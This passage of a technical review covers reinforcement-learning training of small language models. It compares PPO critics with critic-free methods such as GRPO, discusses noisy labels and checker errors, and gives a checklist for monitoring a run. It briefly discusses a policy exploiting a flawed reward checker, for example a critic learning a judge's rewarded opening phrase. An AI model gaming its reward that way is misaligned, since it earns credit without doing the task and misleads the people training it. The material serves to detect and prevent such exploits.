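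Hu and colleagues also applied the drift threshold to single tokens instead of whole answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, that run collapsed by step 1,237, while the run that dropped whole answers was stable to step 2,160. They argue, much as Tian's team does, that removing a token leaves the text after it in place. However, their token rule removed every token that had drifted, including those whose update would have moved them back. DPPO, which also works token by token, keeps those corrections and was stable. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against token limits in general.

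Collecting a new batch for each update also helped. When the trainer instead collected four batches at once and used them in turn, the later ones were up to three updates out of date, and average accuracy on three tests fell from 28.5 to 26.8 per cent.

### No test with wrong rewards

None of the FlashREINFORCE runs used deliberately noisy rewards. The rewards were for a correct final answer or success in a simulated environment, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often those checks were wrong. The drift threshold can't help with such errors because it doesn't depend on the reward.

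Not dividing by the standard deviation should help somewhat. In the earlier example of five false successes among 800 wrong answers, each false success would get an advantage of +0.99 instead of +12.6 under plain REINFORCE++, although Adam may undo part of this reduction. But a suspicious success is easier to find in a group of eight answers, where the other seven failed. With one answer per prompt, a false success looks like any other success, so the trainer would need the prompt's earlier results or a random sample to decide which successes to check again.

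## Deciding whether to add a critic

Critic-free methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. With a critic, the trainer can estimate which tokens changed the chance of success. The critic also learns from thousands of answers, so one odd reward hardly changes its predictions. But the trainer has to run and update a second network, and its predictions can be wrong. A critic rarely seemed worthwhile for answers of a few hundred tokens, but small reasoning models now write tens of thousands, and several teams started using critics again in 2026.

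### What a critic can do about a wrong reward

If the verifier rejects a correct answer, GAE changes each token's advantage by the size of the error times λ raised to the number of tokens that follow. The last token's advantage therefore changes by the full error at any λ, and at λ = 1 every token's does. At λ = 0.95, the advantage of a token 100 places from the end changes by only 0.6 per cent of the error, and the advantages of earlier tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Several recent recipes therefore use λ = 1 − 1/(αT) for an answer of T tokens, which keeps the final reward's weight at the first token near e^(−1/α) at any length. That weight is 0.51 for α = 1.5 and 0.14 for α = 0.5.

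This protects early tokens only from errors that the critic hasn't learned. The critic trains on the verifier's rewards, so it also learns to predict repeated mistakes. If a judge always rewards a certain opening phrase, the critic's prediction will eventually jump to 1 when the phrase appears, and with a low λ most of the credit goes to the phrase itself. A critic could therefore make the model learn the exploit faster. Lv's PPO runs with reversed rewards used a critic, but there was no critic-free run for comparison, so they don't show whether the critic helped.

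### A 2-billion-parameter model that stopped improving

In *JustRL II* (2026), the MiniCPM RL Team trained MiniCPM5-2B on about 100,000 maths problems from three public datasets. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, each up to 128,000 tokens long. The critic-free run used Dr. GRPO's advantages with dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 61 to 74 per cent by step 150, but did not improve over the next 250 steps.

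During the run, answers grew from about 30,000 tokens to about 50,000. The share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from about 1 per cent to 6 to 8 per cent, and 2 to 3 per cent of answers fell into repetition. The trainer discarded 55 to 70 per cent of groups throughout, so it had to generate 2.2 to 3.3 groups for each one it used.

The run with a critic reached 81 per cent by step 334, on what the team describes as the same data and compute. The 7-point gap equals about two of the test's 30 questions. The team attributes the critic-free run's stall to noisy labels and badly matched difficulty in the public data, and to the coarse credit that a group mean gives over very long answers.

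If both runs trained on the same problems, they had the same wrong labels, so the comparison isolates the change of algorithm. It then supports the explanation about credit assignment, but it can't show how much harm the wrong labels did. The support is indirect, because the team also made several adjustments to keep the critic reliable over long answers.

The two runs in the comparison may not have used the same data. The critic-free curve looks like the team's diagnostic run, which used the original problems. The full recipe also includes a three-stage audit that checks the data and adjusts its difficulty to the model. If the critic run used audited problems, part of the 7-point difference comes from better labels and fewer wasted groups. Four runs, with and without a critic on the original and the audited problems, would separate the effect of the critic from that of the audit.

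Answer length probably matters. The critic-free run followed the recipe in *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with GRPO for thousands of steps without changing any settings. Those models scored 54.5 and 64.3 per cent across nine maths tests, using half the compute of more elaborate methods. But *JustRL* capped answers at about 15,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the later limit.

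### Batch size and long tasks

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe the trade with two numbers for each method. *Alignment*, c, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, so 1 means that the average points exactly the right way. The *noise scale*, ν, is the variance of one answer's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. An update from B answers then has an expected cosine with the true gradient of about

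c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the expected cosine above the alignment, c. Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 200, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 128 answers, the expected cosine is 0.56 for PPO and 0.34 for GRPO. With 8,192 answers, it is 0.89 for PPO and 0.94 for GRPO. The two methods are equal at about 3,200 answers.

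Longer tasks tend to raise the noise scale, because each action adds its own random term to the gradient while the outcome remains a single number. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 with 5 actions to 533 with 200 actions.

Wei and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on maths and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as an agent that runs commands in a terminal. They used the same policy loss for GRPO and PPO and varied the batch size. PPO relies more on the critic's predictions when α is lower.

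| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 3B | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| Maths, 3B | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Maths, 3B | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 46.3 |
| Terminal, 4B | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | not run |
| Terminal, 4B | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | not run |
| Terminal, 4B | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | not run |

The critic helped only at small batch sizes. At large ones, relying heavily on it lowered maths scores by about 2 points. PPO with 128 terminal attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts per update, the two scored about the same, and GRPO used 18 to 29 per cent less compute.

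The small-batch saving shrinks for a team that trains only one model. The estimates leave out about 50 GPU-hours of preparatory critic training, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Including it brings PPO to about 141 GPU-hours, which is two fifths of GRPO's total rather than a quarter.

In the terminal comparison, PPO and GRPO also differ in how many tasks each update covers. PPO made one attempt per task and GRPO made 16, so 128 attempts covered 128 tasks under PPO and eight under GRPO. Wei and colleagues measured gradients at other group sizes in maths and found little effect, but didn't repeat the check for terminal tasks. The study also doesn't include a method with a batch-mean baseline, which could cover 128 tasks without a critic. Each terminal setting had only one training run.

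An older result with agents supports the same conclusion. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to use a search engine and found that GRPO's reward collapsed while PPO's stayed stable. The critic wasn't the only difference, because GRPO had its KL penalty in the loss and PPO had it in the reward. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, REINFORCE, which has no critic, also avoided GRPO's collapse, so a critic is apparently not the only remedy.

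### From 1 billion to 397 billion parameters

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a method with a critic against three without one. GRPO-X, the paper's updated version of GRPO, used groups of 16 answers for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and eight for the larger ones. Plain REINFORCE++ and FlashREINFORCE used one answer per prompt. The table gives each model's average over its own set of tests.

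| Model | GRPO-X | S3AC, groups | REINFORCE++ | FlashREINFORCE | S3AC, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 42.7 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5B | 29.5 | 31.4 | 25.0 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35B | 76.4 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 80.9 |
| Intern-S2, 397B | 85.1 | 87.3 | not run | not run | not run |

S3AC takes 27 to 40 per cent more time per policy update than GRPO-X. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scores 0.6 points higher on one model and 1.9 points higher on the other. In the same time, GRPO-X could take about a third more steps, which might close a gap that small. With one answer per prompt, FlashREINFORCE was slightly ahead on R1-Distill. Shen and colleagues advise caution about small differences on that model, and they didn't measure variation between training seeds.

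The gap is much wider at 35 billion parameters, where both single-answer critic-free methods improved and then declined. Entropy and answer length grew rapidly with REINFORCE++, while FlashREINFORCE's answers got shorter. Batch means don't account for differences in difficulty between prompts, but a critic can do so without extra answers.

S3AC also uses the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. In a comparison at 35 billion parameters with a group of answers per prompt, S3AC scored 79.0 without this selection and 80.5 with it. In the matching comparison with one answer per prompt, it scored 74.4 and 76.9, both well below the 80.9 in the main results. I expect different runs or training lengths explain the mismatch, but it makes the full 10-point lead over REINFORCE++ hard to trust. Shen and colleagues also took eight gradient steps per batch, whereas Hu's team designed FlashREINFORCE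 to take one.

The smallest model with a critic is Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues' *Limite 1B* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter maths model also called Violetto. Its developers ran reinforcement learning three times. The first two runs used a group mean and ended in reward collapse, so the developers kept the checkpoints from updates 213 and 179. The third run used a critic and, in only 59 updates, raised accuracy from 91.4 to 94.0 per cent on AIME 2026 and from 43.4 to 50.8 per cent on a harder set of competition problems.

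Prignano and colleagues credit both the critic and a better starting point. Before the third run, they had fine-tuned the model on targeted solutions and averaged checkpoints. That run also doubled the limit on answer length and took fewer gradient steps on each batch of answers. The two collapses are weak evidence about critic-free training in general, because the learning rates were 10 to 20 times the usual 10⁻⁶ and the first run averaged 19 updates per batch. The critic took 501 updates to prepare, plus two more for each of the 59 policy updates.

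### How critics go wrong

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) traced PPO collapses in 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models to the way the critic learned. Trainers often leave out answers cut off at the length limit because the rewards for them are unreliable. If the critic never sees those answers, it learns to predict the reward among finished answers only, and training no longer encourages the policy to finish. A policy that finishes one answer in ten and gets 90 per cent of those right succeeds on only 9 per cent of its attempts, yet this training favours it over a policy that finishes every answer and gets 70 per cent right. In a coding run, the share of unfinished answers approached 100 per cent while the reward among finished ones kept rising.

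Zhou and colleagues leave cut-off answers out of the policy update but keep them for the critic. They also divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, so that prompts whose rewards vary a lot have less influence on the critic. For example, if the critic's prediction is off by 0.1 and a prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, while the critic's mistake adds only 0.01. Finally, they split each batch into four for the critic's updates, so that when an extreme answer triggers gradient clipping, it shrinks the contribution of fewer other answers.

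Compared with ordinary PPO, the best validation scores showed relative gains of 14.9 per cent on coding, 2.3 per cent on AIME and 9.5 per cent on search, with one run each. All the comparisons are with other forms of PPO, so they provide evidence about how to train a critic but don't show whether to have one.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, blame the policy updates instead. In their PPO runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, entropy collapsed or drifted upwards when they took 2 to 16 gradient steps per batch. With a single step on the whole batch, training stayed stable for hundreds of steps. Taking several steps per batch can't explain Zhou's collapses, because those runs always trained on answers from the latest policy. Each explanation may be right for its own setup.

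Even a stable critic can be biased. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, Li's critic scored longer ones lower. Shen's team found a likely cause of this kind of bias. At the start of training, only 5 per cent of their 35-billion-parameter model's answers above 24,000 tokens were right, compared with 62 per cent late in training. A critic prepared only on early answers learns to expect long answers to fail. Shen's team therefore prepared theirs on answers from policies of different strengths. Learning was faster, but that critic also got a different amount of data.

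A critic can also do worse than the group mean. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, with four answers per prompt. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean on this task, but better on a mixture of generated reasoning tasks. A critic that was also given the other three answers and their rewards did better than both. This leaves the gradient unbiased, as RLOO's baseline does. Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which mixes the group mean with the critic's prediction and gives the critic more weight when it predicts rewards well.

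### Flipped rewards and a value implied by the policy

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, get token-level credit without training a second network. Their starting point is that, for the best policy under a KL penalty, the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model reveals how much each token changed the expected reward. VIMPO treats the current policy as if this already held, and gives token t the advantage

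Aₜ = β log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ) − β KLₜ

where KLₜ is the divergence between the two models' whole next-token distributions at that position. The reward doesn't appear in this formula. It enters through a separate loss, ½(Σ Aₜ − (R − R̄))², which adjusts the policy so that an answer's token advantages add up to its reward minus the group mean.

Suppose four of eight answers are right and the verifier wrongly rejects one of them. GRPO changes that answer's advantage from +1 to −0.77, which penalizes all its tokens. VIMPO's token advantages stay the same at that step, because they reflect what the policy has learned from earlier rewards. The mistake only changes the target in the separate loss, from +0.5 to −0.375. This still pushes the answer's probability down, but the wrong reward doesn't affect the rest of the update, and correct rewards on later answers can reverse this effect.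 A wrong reference answer would be harder to correct, because it shifts the log-ratios the same way each time the question comes up in training, and the token advantages then reinforce the shift.

Kang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and flipped each answer's reward independently with a probability of 25 per cent, which halves the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers. After 200 steps, VIMPO averaged 35.9 over four maths tests and GRPO averaged 32.2. With clean rewards and full-length training, VIMPO averaged 39.5 and GRPO averaged 37.4.

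VIMPO leads by 3.7 points with noisy rewards and by 2.1 with clean ones, but the two pairs of scores come from different stages of training. VIMPO learned faster with clean rewards, so its lead at step 200 might have been large even without noise. Clean scores from step 200 would settle this. Each result is a single run, so the test is only weak evidence for token-level credit. It provides no evidence about trained critics, because Kang and colleagues didn't compare VIMPO with PPO. VIMPO also needs a reference model in memory and computes the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.

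### The case for leaving the critic out

Long critic-free runs can work on small models. FlashREINFORCE trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates without collapse, and the two *JustRL* models used the same settings throughout. According to thunlp's *JustRL* code repository, MiniCPM5-1B adopted that recipe in May 2026.

A critic as large as a 2-billion-parameter policy adds about 4 GB of weights at two bytes each. Gradients, 32-bit copies of the weights and Adam's running averages bring the usual total to about 32 GB. That fits on a large GPU but leaves less room for long answers. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues propose replacing the full-sized critic with several lightweight ones, each trained on a different share of the prompts, which reduces the extra memory but doesn't eliminate it. Hu's early comparison of REINFORCE++ with PPO showed that leaving the critic out also saves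 time.

A critic also adds more settings to tune: its learning rate, the length of its preparation, the number of updates per policy step, its gradient clipping and λ. Shen and colleagues gave the critic five times the policy's learning rate, while Prignano's team gave it half. A small team that spends its budget on tuning a critic may have little left for repeated runs.

### Conditions that favour each choice

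For a small model with a reliable verifier, a group mean is a better starting point than a critic when answers stay below about 15,000 tokens and each update can use at least a thousand answers. In the maths experiments at 3 billion parameters, a critic gave no benefit at that batch size. If accuracy stalls, the labels and the difficulty of the prompts should be checked before adding a critic, because the critic would learn from the same faulty rewards.

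A critic is more likely to help when each attempt takes a lot of compute and batches have to be small, as with agents that work through dozens of turns. It is also worth trying when answers run to tens of thousands of tokens and the model has stopped improving on data that someone has already checked. A critic is also a good option when training uses one answer per prompt and the problems vary widely in difficulty.

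Anyone adding a critic can start with λ at or near 1, where a bad critic adds noise but little bias, and lower it only if the critic predicts rewards well on answers it hasn't trained on. If the rewards come from a weak judge, the money is better spent on a second check of the judge's decisions than on a critic, which may learn the judge's mistakes and pass them on to the policy token by token.

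## Setting up and monitoring a run on a small model

A long run on a small model still takes a lot of compute. Each of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models in *JustRL* trained on 32 GPUs for about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. A few days of checks beforehand add little to that. The procedure below is for a model of that size, trained on maths problems with known answers and scored by a rule-based checker.

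| Step | What to do | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the rewards | Check 100 labels, 100 accepted answers and 100 rejected answers by hand | Experiments on wrong labels; ordinary sampling theory |
| 2. Measure success | Sample 16 answers to every prompt | Arithmetic and common practice |
| 3. Sort the prompts | Postpone those the model never solves | One small experiment; a long run did well without it |
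| 4. Choose settings | Group mean, eight answers per prompt, no KL penalty, 32-bit log-probabilities | Two long runs and a few controlled comparisons |
| 5. Run a pilot | Train for about 400 steps, with controls | Habit for the pilot, experiments for the controls |
| 6. Train | Watch held-out accuracy first, and recheck the checker at the end | Mostly habit |

### Five errors in 100

Suppose someone works through 100 randomly chosen training problems and finds five wrong reference answers. The best estimate of the error rate is 5 per cent, but a sample this small fits a wide range of rates. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

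( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

If 5 of 100 sampled problems have wrong labels, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 2.2 to 11.2 per cent. In a dataset of about 17,000 problems, the size *JustRL* used, that means between 370 and 1,900 wrong labels. Finding 20 errors in 400 problems would narrow the interval to 3.3–7.6 per cent. Finding none in 100 would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 3.7 per cent.

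The longer *JustRL* run took 4,380 steps with 256 prompts each, so every problem came up about 66 times. Any wrong label would have come up just as often, and Zhu and Kang's experiments suggest that such fixed errors do real damage. Once the rate of wrong labels has been estimated, a useful next step is to check problems where the model keeps giving the same answer and the label disagrees. This check finds more errors per hour, but it can't be used to estimate the overall rate because the sample isn't random.

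The checker's false-positive and false-negative rates need separate estimates. Suppose 20 of 100 sampled answers are right and the checker makes five mistakes. If it accepted five of the 80 wrong answers, the false-positive rate is about 6 per cent. If it rejected five of the 20 right answers, the false-negative rate is 25 per cent.

Hand-checking 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers gives a firmer estimate of both error rates. If the checker accepts 20 per cent of the model's answers and the hand-check finds five mistakes in each sample, then out of 1,000 answers the checker accepts 200, of which about 10 are wrong, and rejects 800, of which about 40 are right. That makes about 230 right answers and 770 wrong ones, so the false-positive rate is 10/770, or 1.3 per cent, and the false-negative rate is 40/230, or 17 per cent. Given the uncertainty in the rejected sample alone, the false-negative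 rate could be anywhere from 8 to 32 per cent.

Each answer in these samples should come from a different prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight answers to the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 100 answers taken eight per problem carry about as much information as 21 independent answers (100/(1 + 7 × 0.53)).

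### Testing the checker without a person

Some checker faults show up without any hand-checking. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that keep their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and tested four checkers on the answer forms each is meant to handle. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewritten answers. With the default LaTeX settings of the widely used math-verify library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures. Many of the faults are easy to fix. The percentages above aren't error rates for a training run, because models don't write every variant equally often.

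The same test should include wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative error of 0.01 per cent, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a worse checker, which looked for the right number anywhere before the final answer and accepted 83 per cent of wrong completions. A strict checker accepted none.

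Results are mixed on how much a more lenient checker helps. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small verifier model that rechecks answers the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected answers were right, and rechecking raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points while adding 6 per cent to the time per step. In *JustRL*, a checker meant to reject fewer right answers lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 50 to 45 per cent. Its developers suggest that strict marking had taught the model to be precise. The lenient checker may also have accepted more wrong answers, or the difference may be chance, since 5 points is one or two questions and each setting had one run. I would fix known faults in the rules first and add a model only if the hand-check still shows many false negatives.

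### Postponing prompts instead of deleting them

Sampling 16 answers to each of 17,000 problems produces 272,000 answers, as many as *JustRL* generated in 133 training steps, or 3 per cent of its longer run. Sampling them doesn't require computing gradients.

A model may still be able to solve a prompt that it has failed 16 times in a row. If it solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, it has a 44 per cent chance of failing 16 consecutive attempts and a 4 per cent chance of failing 64. It therefore makes sense to set aside prompts that fail all 16 attempts and sample them again every few hundred steps.

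Deleting problems that the model can't solve at first could remove some it would later learn to solve, as Tattersall (2026) shows in *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*. Tattersall trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to multiply, on one GPU and for at most 24 hours per run. Before training, the model solved 30 per cent of three-digit multiplications and no four-digit ones. Tattersall's sampler shifted training towards problems the model solved some of the time, and the best model finished at 92 per cent on four-digit problems. Multiplication may suit this approach unusually well, because longer problems use the same procedure as shorter ones, whereas hard competition problems often need an idea that the easy ones don't teach.

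Practitioners disagree about whether to filter prompts by difficulty. Wolfe describes removing prompts that are too easy or too hard, but also quotes Lambert's advice to include trivial and nearly impossible questions in every large batch. The *JustRL* runs improved steadily without any filter, so filtering mainly saves compute. Wolfe's advice to remove guessable questions matters more, because a difficulty filter can keep them. A model that only guesses answers a four-option multiple-choice question correctly 25 per cent of the time, so the filter would treat the question as neither too easy nor too hard.

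### Two long runs at 1.5 billion parameters

Hu, Liu and colleagues posted ProRL v2 in August 2025. It extends *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier work on training for thousands of steps. The settings below come from NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* and from *JustRL*, which also lists ProRL v2's group sizes.

| | ProRL v2 | *JustRL* |
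|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | The same, and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B |
| Tasks | Maths, code, science, instructions, puzzles | Maths |
| Advantage | REINFORCE++-baseline | GRPO |
| Answers per prompt | 16 to 32 | 8 |
| Clipping limits | 0.8 and 1.28 | 0.8 and 1.28 |
| KL penalty | k2 loss, with a new reference every 200–500 steps | None |
| Unanimous groups | Discarded and replaced | Kept |
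| Length | Penalty switched on and off; limit of 16,000 tokens, later 8,000 | No penalty; limit of 16,000 tokens |
| Steps | 3,000 | 4,380 and 3,440 |

On nine maths tests, the distilled DeepSeek model averaged 37.7 per cent before training, 53.1 after ProRL v2 and 54.9 after *JustRL*. The other *JustRL* model rose from 56.7 to 64.3. The comparison favours *JustRL* because it trained only on maths. *JustRL* also estimates that it used half as much compute as ProRL v2, assuming that ProRL v2 discarded half its answers.

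ProRL v2 had nearly stopped improving by step 3,000, although NVIDIA had written that performance keeps improving with more steps. *BroRL* (2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, continued training the same model. On a different set of maths tests, its score rose from 61.7 to 62.1 after 225 more steps and was 62.0 after 535. Raising the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 512 raised the score to 63.0 in 191 steps. That change also made each batch eight times as large and, by *BroRL*'s scaling rule, nearly tripled the learning rate, so the extra answers per prompt may not account for the whole gain.

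The two recipes show that long critic-free training can work at this size, but they don't show which parts are necessary. NVIDIA doesn't test ProRL v2's parts separately or compare its estimator with GRPO. *JustRL* left out most of those parts and did about as well. However, it didn't check its labels or repeat runs with different seeds, and its two starting models both derive from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

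### Settings for the first run

Either group-based estimator is a reasonable start. OpenRLHF's developers call REINFORCE++-baseline the best choice for verifiable rewards, but it is their own method. Having enough answers in each batch matters more than the choice of estimator. Eight answers to each of 128 prompts is a sensible minimum, and *JustRL* used twice as many prompts.

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for using at least eight answers per prompt. The distilled DeepSeek model was trained on grade-school maths with two seeds per setting. Its MATH-500 score rose from 70.8 to 75.7 with 16 answers per prompt and to 73.2 with four, though 16 answers took more sampling. A larger group isn't always better, as a 7-billion-parameter model did much better with four on one test.

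If a rule-based checker gives the rewards and has passed its tests, the KL penalty can start at zero, which avoids storing a reference model. If a learned judge gives the rewards, a small penalty is a reasonable precaution. Tattersall got a substantial gain from removing the penalty only on groups whose answers all received the same reward, where the penalty would otherwise have been the whole update.

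The weights can stay in 16-bit, but the log-probabilities should be in 32-bit, as in Lambert's example code. Before the first update, the trainer should recompute the token probabilities for a few hundred generated answers and compare them with the generator's. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* ignores tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of 2 in one direction or 5 in the other. If many tokens differ by that much before training begins, the software needs fixing.

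Like verl's code, NVIDIA's subtracts the group mean and then a token-weighted batch mean, so anyone who copies it should also keep the filter that discards groups whose responses all received the same reward.

Starting without a length penalty is safer. Lee and colleagues rewarded right answers for being short and also tried penalising wrong answers for their length. Every run with the penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even at the smallest weight of 0.01. In *JustRL*, penalising answers that came near the token limit cut entropy by more than half and lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55 to 50 per cent. ProRL v2 used a length penalty successfully, but kept it off most of the time.

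### The pilot and its controls

A pilot of about 400 steps would have been long enough to catch the collapses that YSS and colleagues saw between steps 160 and 360. But it is too short to show which of several initially stable settings will work best, because the *JustRL* run with a length penalty fell behind only after about 2,000 steps.

Four more runs of the same length help to explain a gain:

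- **Random rewards.** A coin flip decides each reward. If held-out accuracy still rises, correctness didn't cause that part of the gain.
- **Format-only rewards.** Any readable final answer earns a 1. If accuracy rises by 10 points here and by 12 with the real checker, the model has mostly learned to present its answers.
- **A second seed.** This can reveal an unreliable setup but can't prove that one is reliable. If 30 per cent of seeds collapse, two runs will both survive 49 per cent of the time.
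- **A second model family.** Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), an InternLM model kept collapsing under plain GRPO despite extra data filtering and tuning.

The pilot and controls together take 2,000 steps, nearly half as many as the longer *JustRL* run. A team that can't run them all should keep the second seed and the format-only run. The test problems should be newer than the model.

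### What to do when a chart changes

Held-out accuracy is the main measure, and a different checker from the one used in training should score it. The other charts help diagnose problems. Most of the tests below come from reasoning and practitioners' habits, and nobody has measured how often they lead to the right diagnosis.

| Sign | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises, held-out accuracy stays flat | The policy exploits the checker, or memorises the training problems | Score held-out answers with the training checker too. A rise there points to exploitation; no rise points to memorisation |
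| KL jumps | Learning rate too high; old answers; mismatch between generator and trainer; a reward exploit | Compare the two systems on identical weights, read the answers with the highest KL, then repeat from an earlier checkpoint at half the learning rate |
| Entropy falls | Normal learning, or loss of alternative solutions | Measure pass@16 on held-out problems. If it holds up, continue |
| More truncation or repetition | Limit too low; long failures weigh too much; the end marker is missing from the loss | Regenerate cut-off answers with twice the limit. If few finish correctly, check for loops and compare the lengths of right and wrong answers |
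| More zero-variance groups | Prompts now too easy; prompts too hard; the checker rejects everything | Count all-right and all-wrong groups separately, and hand-check the all-wrong ones |
| Tool calls stop | The tool fails; the software can't read the calls; answers without the tool earn as much | Replay saved calls, then compare rewards with and without the tool on the same prompts |

The first test works because a trick that exploits the checker usually earns reward on new problems too, while a memorised answer doesn't. Both can happen in one run, so a person should still read some of the newly rewarded answers.

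KL charts can mislead when the recipe replaces its reference model during training. ProRL v2 replaces it at regular intervals and also when KL spikes, which resets the measured KL to zero without changing the policy. Measuring KL against a saved copy of the original model shows the total drift. A low KL isn't necessarily bad. Lambert lists a KL that stays at zero as unhealthy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Ghosh's maths runs had low KL and the highest accuracy.

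Lambert's range of 5 to 30 per cent for the share of clipped tokens is only a rough guide, since stable runs can stay well below it. The chart's name can also be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues read their "completion clipped ratio" as the share of updates that were clipped, but it closely follows answer length, so it is probably the share of answers cut off at the token limit.

Both rises and falls in entropy are worth monitoring. In runs prone to collapse, YSS and colleagues improved stability by suppressing tokens whose updates were expected to raise entropy. Suppressing tokens whose updates were expected to lower it made the collapse happen sooner. These interventions are better evidence that rising entropy contributes to collapse than a chart showing entropy and reward changing together.

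If an agent stops using its tools, removing any extra reward is a good first step. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added frequent small rewards for prediction to the reward for finishing a task, and agents with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all collapsed under GRPO. The experiment doesn't show that extra rewards also make agents stop calling tools, but a run without them would test that directly.

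Some bugs barely show up on any chart. Lambert's list of these silent bugs includes training on the prompt's tokens and attaching the reward to the wrong token. Both will show up if you run one update on two short answers, one right and one wrong, and print the advantage of every token.

After training, someone should draw new samples of 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from the final model. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the checker's errors at the start and end of training because the answers it judges change. They cite a checker without reference answers that correctly rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's. A checker with reference answers should lose less accuracy as the model improves, but few studies have measured this during training.
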